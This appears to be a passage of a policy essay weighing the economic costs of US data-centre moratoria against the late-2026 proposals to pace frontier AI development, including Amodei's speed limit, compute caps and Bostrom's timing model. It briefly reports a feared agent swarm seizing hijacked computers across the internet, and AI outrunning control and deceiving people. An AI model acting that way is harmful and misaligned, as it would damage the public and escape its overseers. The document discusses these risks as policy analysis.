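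Texas accounts for nearly 30% of the 2028 total, and Barkin and colleagues calculate the length of a freeze there from the legislative calendar. The grid operator aims to file its audit by 10 December, and the freeze would have been short if permits had resumed soon afterwards. If permits instead wait for the legislature, whose regular session runs from 12 January to 31 May, the freeze would last about eight months in all. If they wait for new laws to take effect in late summer, it would last nearly a year.

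All of these figures depend on lists of planned projects, which differ. The newsletter Slow Boring found that Pew and the Manhattan Institute differ on where data centres are, and that nobody seems sure how fast companies are building them. Developers may also announce more projects than they mean to finish. If so, a 40% share of "planned" capacity overstates how much construction a pause would prevent.

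### The argument that existing models are enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat the invention of AI methods, the building of products and the spread of those products through the economy as separate stages. The last stage is slow because organisations have to rearrange their work and, in risky fields, establish that a system is reliable. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric power because owners first had to redesign buildings and production around it. On this account, AI could transform the economy, but over decades.

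Narayanan and Kapoor's view supports a low estimate of the value that a short pause in training would forfeit, whether or not scaling has stalled. If organisations are the bottleneck, even a much better model adds little in the short run. Andreessen made a similar point in April when he said that eight billion people are slow to adapt.

MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, apply the idea to the restrictions. They wrote two weeks after the vote that "for almost all normal business uses, existing models are capable enough". Developers were spending enormous sums on ever smaller relative improvements because each feared that its rival would pull ahead, a prisoner's dilemma in which both would do better if neither raced. When data centres are scarce, training costs more and a rival is less likely to get a breakthrough, so each company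 can spend less on training and use more of its chips to serve customers, which is where the revenue is.

They also borrow the analyst Paul Kedrosky's argument that if the industry can support 100 new data centres but plans 1,000, local opposition that blocks the other 900 saves companies from wasting money.

MacCarthy and Klaus think that new models bring little, and they conclude that slower building would do little harm and perhaps some good. Andreessen did not combine these two views in his 2024 remarks.

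Their evidence that existing models suffice is thin, though. They point out that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has levelled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. Customers may be avoiding it because of its price, not because cheaper models do everything they want. And because that revenue is growing, a constant 11% share means spending on Fable 5 is growing too.

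*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which Epoch AI published in November, suggests that models have room for improvement. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In hand grading, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. That is a large gap between two models that roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks and that customers might regard as interchangeable.

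Epoch's research tasks are harder to do well than most office work, and two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. Better software around the models might also fix the failures Epoch describes, such as relying on first attempts and reusing old ideas. But a researcher who wants work that needs no correction can't yet say that existing models are enough.

### Why use needs buildings too

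Unlike a ban on data centres, a cap on training runs leaves a developer free to buy as many chips as it likes to serve customers. This is the best reply to MacCarthy and Klaus, and an opponent of data-centre bans can make it while believing that scaling has stalled completely.

Whether users lose anything depends on how developers use the chips they have. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for training and research and 40 for customers. It plans to double its total to 200, with 80 for customers, but a moratorium limits it to 150.

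| Response to the moratorium | Training and research | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| No moratorium | 120 | 80 |
| Developer keeps its old shares | 90 | 60 |
| Developer protects its customers | 70 | 80 |

If the developer keeps its old split of chips between training and customers, customers get a quarter less computing than planned. If it protects customers, the whole cut falls on training. If scaling has stalled in the strict sense, the lost training would have added almost nothing, so the moratorium loses almost nothing. If scaling still works, the developer gives up better models to keep its customers. The reply that "use needs chips too" is therefore weaker than it first seems against someone who believes in a stall, because that person thinks many chips are doing nothing useful and could serve customers instead.

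OpenAI's behaviour in 2025 partly supports the bottom row, since it did not use half of its chips for a giant pretraining run while customers needed them. But OpenAI could then improve its models with less compute, and a company that feared falling behind might put training ahead of customers.

The reserve would also run out. If the developer in the example could never grow beyond 100 units and moved all 60 training units to serving customers, it could handle 2.5 times as much use. If use grew as fast as the world's capacity to run AI agents, which Epoch AI put at 4.6-fold in a year, the 60 units would last about seven months. Epoch's figure measures chip capacity, not customer demand, which may well grow more slowly.

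Part of that growth doesn't need new buildings. Beyond the growth in raw computing power, a factor of about 1.8 came largely from newer chips. The restrictions limit new sites and their electricity, but companies can still put newer chips into their existing data centres. Power and cooling limit this option too, because newer chips often need more power and different cooling.

Size limits restrict training more than use. If a chip like Nvidia's H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, a 25-megawatt site can power about 18,000 of them. That is close to the 20,000 H200s that Moonshot reportedly used, but the more than 100,000 chips behind GPT-6 Astra would need at least 140 megawatts. Developers can spread ordinary requests over many small, distant sites, but a frontier training run is much harder to split because the chips must constantly exchange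 results. A ban on large sites is therefore partly a limit on training, though it was written out of concern for power and water infrastructure.

Some measures close that route. Mandan, North Dakota, votes on 15 December on a measure that would prohibit several data centres whose combined demand reaches 25 megawatts. Hollis's threshold would cover even a very small site.

### Whether chips for use are scarce

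Moonshot's shortage of capacity for Kimi K3 is weak evidence about American developers, because the company is under export controls. In the United States, companies more often complain about electricity. According to Caltech, data-centre operators admit that getting enough power is their main bottleneck. Gas turbines for generating it on site are also scarce, and some operators are buying mothballed nuclear plants that will take years to restart. Companies probably wouldn't do this if they had idle capacity, though they may be preparing for demand that never arrives.

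MacCarthy and Klaus see signs of weaker demand. Corporations are moving from frontier models to cheap open-weight ones and using software that sends each task to the least expensive model that can do it. Goldman Sachs has stopped non-engineers from using advanced AI tools, partly because of the cost. Smaller models need less compute per task, so switching to them would also reduce the harm from a limit on data centres.

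A shortage of chips today can be followed by a surplus. Gradient Flow's *12 GW announced. 5 GW under construction. What happens next?* distinguishes demand from an attractive return. If companies sell AI for less than it costs to provide, as LeCun suspects, customers will want more of it than the available chips can supply. They would want less at a price that covered the costs, and a company that had been short of chips could then have too many. Whether a new data centre is worth building depends on demand at that higher price.

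Gartner, a research and advisory firm, estimated in October that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue in that period, or about 51 cents for each dollar spent. Buildings built in 2029 will earn money after 2030, so the ratio makes the investment look somewhat worse than it is. Revenue also leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. However, chips lose their value quickly, so revenue in the 2030s may not make up for spending in 2026.

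### What use has yielded so far

The Bank of England estimated in November that AI has added about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since early 2024, which MacCarthy and Klaus cite as proof that the benefits are modest. The gain is modest relative to the spending, but it is faster than the best-known low forecast, Acemoglu's, of about 0.7 points over ten years. At the Bank's rate, AI would add 1 to 2 points in ten years, and it has already added 0.25 to 0.5 in the two and a half years since early 2024. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different economies and probably use different measures of productivity.

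Economists at Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years, several times the gain implied by the Bank's rate. Amodei's forecast and the 30% yearly growth in Bayesian Investor's model are higher still.

The highest forecasts depend on much better models. Nobody expects today's systems to raise growth to 30% a year, however well companies learn to use them. Someone who thinks models will barely improve should therefore use the lower forecasts to estimate the value a limit would forfeit.

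Even at the Bank's estimated rate, gains in an economy the size of the United States, with output of about $30 trillion, would be worth $300 billion to $600 billion a year after ten years. If a moratorium delayed the whole process by one year, output would be 0.1% to 0.2% lower, or about $30 billion to $60 billion a year. The true loss should be smaller, because the state pauses would delay only part of the new construction and existing data centres keep running. But productivity gains from a new technology often start slowly, and a delay would cost more if they were about to speed up.

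This value is real, so a limit on data centres would have a cost. The value is small next to Gartner's $7 trillion but large next to the cost of most safety rules, so whether it is "enormous" depends on the comparison.

### Investment is not the benefit

Many warnings about data-centre bans concern the economy as a whole. The economics blogger Noah Smith titled a post *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*. According to Gradient Flow, a serious pause would be a risk to the wider economy if spending on AI is helping to support it. Sacks's remark in May about halting the economy also concerned this spending.

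Building a data centre adds to GDP in the year of construction, even if the building then stands empty, whereas the public benefits from AI through later use. A ban on construction would therefore reduce GDP immediately, even if the data centres would have been useless.

The immediate effect on American output is smaller than the amount spent, because GDP subtracts imports. If a company spends $100 on servers and buys $70 worth of them abroad, American output rises by only $30. Neil Shearing of the consultancy Capital Economics estimated in November that a pullback in AI investment could take about 0.3 percentage points off American growth. Taiwan and Korea, which supply the equipment, would be hurt more. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that a colleague of Shearing's expected no recession if demand for AI services held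 up, since long construction schedules would spread the adjustment over time.

That is much less than the 1.52 points of growth behind Sacks's claim. The two figures measure different things, since Sacks's counts all spending on computers, software and research before subtracting imports, and Shearing's is for a partial retreat. Capital Economics also expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028. If that forecast is right, some of the data centres a moratorium would forbid would not have been built anyway.

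The Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* uses nuclear power to argue that a country that stops building may be unable to start again. Nuclear power has stayed at about 19% of American electricity generation since the late 1980s, while China now runs 61 reactors and is building 39 more. The comparison doesn't depend on models improving, because a data centre could be useful for the computing it provides, as a reactor is for its electricity. The worry is reasonable for permanent bans. Most of the state pauses have an end date or a condition for ending, although a condition that depends on a legislature can take a long time to meet.

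### The market fall of 5 November

Two days after the election, the S&P 500 fell by more than 4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 by 6.4%, wiping out $2.3 trillion of market value. Stock and Thornton reported that investors expected tighter regulation. President Trump blamed the Democrats' victories. If that explanation were right, opponents of regulation would have a powerful figure for the value that limits on AI would forfeit.

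MacCarthy and Klaus, who put the loss at about $3 trillion, say that blaming it on the restrictions rewrites history. AI shares were falling before anyone voted. Gartner published its estimate on 14 October, and CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of AI chips, soon lost 17% of its value. Similar companies fell too. MacCarthy and Klaus conclude that investors had realised the industry was overbuilding.

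The October falls show that investors were worried about returns, but they don't explain why the largest fall came on 5 November. There is also some evidence that investors had overlooked the politics. Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* (2026) reported in August that shares in data-centre companies were still rising after New York's moratorium and the new obstacles in Texas and Pennsylvania. If so, the election could have made investors notice the politics all at once. The two explanations also reinforce each other, because shares fall furthest on bad news when their prices assume that everything will go well.

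The pattern of gains and losses could help to distinguish fear of regulation from fear of a glut. A ban on new data centres should raise the value of those already built, as a ban on new houses would raise the price of old ones, whereas fear of a glut should lower it. CoreWeave's shares had regained some of their losses by mid-November, which fits the regulation explanation slightly better, but they did so around the time of its earnings report. The election also changed control of Congress, and investors may have been thinking about taxes or competition law.

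Anyone who blames regulation for the whole fall in share prices assumes that the forbidden data centres would have made a great deal of money. That is hard to reconcile with the belief that scaling has stalled, unless the money was to come from running existing models. If the fall was due to overbuilding, regulation did not forfeit the lost trillions, because that value never existed. Either way, share prices reflect the profit shareholders expect, which leaves out most of what users gain and any harm to people living next to the data centres.

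## The September 2026 call to slow frontier AI development

For most of this debate, the people warning that AI was moving too fast worked outside the leading companies or had left them. In September 2026 the companies' chief executives issued the warning. Claiming that AI had stalled now meant contradicting the people training the models, and the best-known opponents of limits didn't do so. They said that the dangers were imaginary or that China would benefit from a slowdown.

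### From June to September

On 4 June Anthropic called for a mechanism to pause frontier development. That month Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

The next step was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by AI company employees published on 28 July. It says that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to control them, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for setting the pace, but they don't ask anyone to slow down. The statement's website lists 1,171 signatories, though the title of Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers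 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) gives a higher figure. They include Amodei, Jared Kaplan, who was first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A day after publication, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

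Amodei went further on Saturday 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, the break-in at Hugging Face made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

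Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would get roughly the access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei named no rate or end date, though he hoped that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two" before models became critically dangerous.

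He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Altman agreed the same day. In his reply, reproduced in Reece (2026), *Pacing the frontier*, he wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators the same kind of access, but he did not commit OpenAI to a slower rate. Musk also backed the call, as Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, and so did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

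The July statement's signatories asked for the ability to slow down, which a person can want without thinking it is time to do so. Some coverage blurred this distinction, including the Wall Street Journal's *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026), which describes the statement as endorsing a coordinated slowdown.

### The proposals of November

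Two months later, there was still little agreement on what pacing would involve. Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, "No one knows what that means". He prefers pacing to a pause because a country that halts may resume in a worse position. But he warned that opponents would attack proposals nobody had made and that supporters would promise benefits that would never arrive.

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a rule that blocks the training or deployment of models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

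Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. It will keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days, though safety and security staff may use it. It also put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the choice of 14 days rather than 60 to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

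On 18 November, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, had proposed a stricter limit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies publish audited accounts of how they use their chips, then cap the share that goes to improving capabilities. Senator Sanders's bill on data centres would instead restrict construction.

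| Proposal | What it would limit | How long | Condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nothing yet | No period given | None, since it asks only for tools |
| Amodei's first essay, September | The rate at which capabilities improve | Perhaps a year or two gained | Companies have taken adequate time on safety, and outsiders confirm it |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November | Use of its newest model in capabilities research | 14 days for each model | The period runs out |
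| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November | One training run | At least six weeks | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | Use of any company's much stronger new model in capabilities research | 60 to 90 days at first | The period runs out, but an agency could lengthen it |
| Larsen and Dean's cap | Share of compute spent on capabilities research | From January 2027 | A more durable policy replaces it |
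| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill | New data centres above 20 megawatts and large AI facilities | Indefinite | Congress passes a comprehensive AI law |

Only the last of these would directly reduce the computing power available to customers. Larsen and Dean's cap would probably increase it. In their illustration, a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for customers would, under the cap, use 19% for research and 51% for customers. Someone who thinks that models have stopped improving should welcome this, because they would consider the research useless and customers would get 2.7 times as much compute.

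### How much delay the proposals would buy

A 14-day wait sets a company back by less than 14 days, because its researchers keep working with the old model. Suppose the new model would let them work 20% faster. During the wait they complete 14 days of work at the old pace instead of 16.8, and once they have the new model they can make up the missing 2.8 in a little over two days. If the new model doubled their speed, the loss would be seven days. These delays add up over successive models, and they are longest when AI is speeding up research most, which is when Amodei wants the waits to slow development.

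Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, published estimates from the group's forecasting model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The estimates are medians of wide distributions.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
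| 60-to-90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland's model makes a generous assumption about the longer wait, because it applies that wait to every small improvement. In the model, the six-week delay in pretraining causes an overall delay of only two or three days, since researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. He suspects this is slightly too low. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

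Critics who wanted a greater slowdown said that these delays were trivial. Olle Häggström had compared Amodei to a driver slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the dangerous level. Even if every day of waiting delayed development by a full day, the six waits would total 84 days.

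These forecasts come from people who expect very fast progress, and the size of the delay they predict depends on that expectation. If progress had stalled, the newest model would speed up research no more than the last one did, and developers would lose nothing by waiting. An opponent who calls the waiting period ruinous therefore has to believe that AI is already speeding up its own development. There is some evidence for that. The Straits Times reports that METR, which now evaluates Anthropic, found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

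### What opponents replied

President Trump responded in Doonbeg, Ireland, on Sunday 13 September, a day after Amodei's essay. The Associated Press story, carried by ChinaTechNews as *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), quotes him blaming "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen". He accepted that some guardrails might be possible but gave no details, and said that whoever wins with AI wins. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that he was asked about a slowdown while the industry's own leaders were requesting one.

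On 26 September, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to an Al Jazeera story that ChinaTechNews republished as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He compared fears about AI to what he calls the hoaxes of global warming and Russian collusion, and said the people behind them wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

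Sacks, whom the Journal still described as a White House AI adviser, defended minimal regulation that first weekend. He and others in Silicon Valley also attacked Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned with a widely read warning about the end of the world. They said Coxon had coordinated with nonprofit groups that favour government controls, which Coxon denied. Even if they were right, that would not show whether the warning was true.

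| Speaker | Says AI has stalled | Denies the danger | Cites China | Cites lost growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, 13 September | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trump, 26 September | No, he defends "our progress" | Yes, as a hoax | Yes | Only in general terms |
| Sacks, September | No | Questions a critic's motives | Yes, in July over Kimi K3 | Yes, in May |
| LeCun, October | Only that language models can't reach human level | Yes | No | No |

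Sacks's row combines statements from several months, so it describes his position and not a single speech.

None of these replies contains the contradiction. Trump's beliefs that AI is progressing and that slowing it would help China are consistent. His denial of danger is weaker, because someone who expects much more capable systems needs a reason to think they will be safe. Trump gives none in his remarks, while LeCun at least argues that current AI mostly replays what people already know.

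Trump's administration accepted some oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that on 29 September he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei counts the accord as support for embedded evaluators. It let the companies decide how fast to develop AI, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead and police themselves.

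Other critics thought the call served Anthropic. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump's allies called the concerns overblown or self-serving. The academic Dave Karpf, who wants more regulation, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that the industry should not set its own speed, because Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two quarters and was about to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. A leader does gain if everyone agrees to hold their positions. That is a reason to let somebody else write the rules, but it doesn't show whether progress is too fast.

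### China and the size of the lead

Trump's two statements about China are in tension. If the United States leads "by a lot", it can lose a few weeks and still be ahead. According to Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei likewise argues that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that tighter export controls can slow China in the meantime.

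The worry has more substance if the lead is six to nine months, as Sacks estimated in June. By Lifland's figures, a 14-day wait delays the later milestone by four weeks, which is 10% to 15% of such a lead. The 60-to-90-day wait would use up two-fifths to four-fifths of it, and a year's delay would use up all of it. So the China argument is weak against what Anthropic has done, but strong against a long slowdown that binds only American companies.

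This calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep their own pace, but a slower leader would give them less to distil, and nobody knows how large that effect is.

Lifland accepts the arithmetic but reaches the opposite conclusion to Trump's. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any American lead, so the United States should pause AI research as soon as it can and use the pause to seek a deal with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Trump has ruled out technical cooperation, but around the time of Xi's visit in September the two governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

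### What Anthropic's share price can show

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September, and Trump dismissed the idea the next day. When American exchanges opened on Monday, traders were reacting to both the proposal and the government's refusal to help with it. A rise in share prices could have meant that they didn't fear a slowdown or that they didn't expect one. Anthropic's own shares were not yet publicly traded.

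The November announcement is a cleaner test, because Anthropic had by then sold shares to the public and was limiting itself. The Straits Times reports that after the company said it would delay its next model, its shares were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading on 30 November, which implies a previous close of about $91.50. The week before, they had dipped below their initial offering price of $83.

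That is evidence against the idea that investors saw the delay as a disaster, but it's weak evidence that the delay was free. If a delay of d years pushes back all of a company's future profits, and investors discount those profits at a yearly rate r, the value of the company falls by

loss = 1 − e^(−r·d).

With r at 10%, a six-week delay reduces value by 1.1%, a 90-day delay by 2.4% and a full-year delay by 9.5%. A 1.1% loss could easily go unnoticed in a share price that had risen at least 10% from its low in about a week for other reasons. The price may also have risen because investors were relieved that the waiting period was 14 days rather than 60.

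As with the November market fall, share prices reflect expected profit, not what users gain. If every company had to slow down, each could spend less on training while charging customers the same, so their shares might rise even as customers waited longer for better models. If only one company slowed down, its shares might fall steeply because customers moved to a rival, but the public would lose very little.

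### Matthew Barnett on growth

The strongest case against the call came from people who believe in rapid AI progress more firmly than Trump does. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, argues that stopping AI would stop most future economic growth. (He is not the Barnett who studied the compute needed for research.) His reasoning is fairly conventional economics. Living standards rise mainly because people find new ideas, the number of researchers can't grow forever when birth rates are falling, and AI that does research and other work would remove that limit.

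The share of growth that stopping AI would forfeit depends on the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that the economy grows at 2% a year without further AI progress and 10% with it. After 20 years, output is 1.49 times today's level in the first case and 6.73 times in the second. Stopping AI would then forfeit 92% of the growth over those 20 years, so Barnett's "most" would be right. If AI instead adds 0.15 percentage points to annual growth, the middle of the Bank of England's estimate of its recent effect, stopping it would forfeit about 8%. A ban on new models alone would forfeit less than that, because companies would keep finding uses for the old ones.

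Barnett therefore makes the loss claim by rejecting the stall claim. He can't borrow support from anyone who says that models have levelled off.

The main reply is that slowing AI would sacrifice far less output than stopping it. In the same example, output after 20 years is 7% lower with a one-year delay and 0.3% lower with a two-week delay, against 78% lower if AI stops for good. Amodei and Altman mostly support delay, so an argument about a permanent stop overstates the loss many times over. The argument applies better to Lifland's pause, which could last for many years.

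Barnett still has a good answer. When the economy is nearly seven times its present size, 7% of it is worth about half of everything the world produces today, and the loss recurs every year until growth slows. If he is right about AI, even a short delay is expensive. Supporters of pacing can't dismiss his view of AI as hype, because they mostly share it. Amodei opens his September essay by predicting that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years and greatly speed up growth, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants to slow down because he thinks the risk of losing everything outweighs the harm of waiting.

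### Nick Bostrom on lives lost to delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures that delay in lives. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Everyone alive will die without some great advance in medicine, so the risk of the operation has to be weighed against the certainty of dying without it.

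His simplest comparison assumes that people now alive have an average of about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as that of a healthy young adult, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Building it would then raise life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

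This says whether to build superintelligence at all, and delay is a different matter, because waiting may make it safer. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if developers go ahead now, m the share of people who die in a normal year, and Δ the amount by which a year of safety work would cut p. A person who cares only about surviving to enjoy a much longer life should prefer to wait a year if

(1 − m)(1 − p + Δ) > 1 − p, which is roughly Δ > (1 − p)·m.

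About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so m is about 0.75%. If p is 20%, a year's delay is worth it when it cuts the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to cut it by about 6 percentage points.

Bostrom's fuller models add quality of life, discounting, and diminishing returns to safety work. For many plausible parameter values, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. This is closer to Amodei's position than it first appears, because he also thinks that a pause in 2023 would have been wasted and that today's models finally give safety researchers something to learn from. The two might still disagree about whether it is time to pause.

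The largest objection is to Bostrom's deliberate choice to count only people who are already alive. A catastrophe would also prevent every later generation from existing, and if they count, almost any delay that lowers the risk is justified. Bostrom made this case himself in a 2003 essay, *Astronomical Waste*, where he argued that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of millions of years. He has not abandoned that argument, and in the new paper he considers what follows if one leaves it aside.

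A reader who accepts his narrower frame can still favour a slowdown, and the dispute is then about Δ. Lifland thinks nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe, which suggests that a one-year slowdown might achieve little and a decade-long one a lot. Bostrom assumes in his models that the returns to delay diminish sooner.

The stall claim supports neither the case for slowing down nor the case for haste. If present methods never lead to superintelligence, the 60 million deaths a year will happen whether or not developers slow down, so delay causes none of the deaths Bostrom describes. It also prevents no catastrophe, because none was going to happen. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that progress continues that far, the expected deaths from delay and from haste both shrink to a tenth, and the comparison between them does not change.
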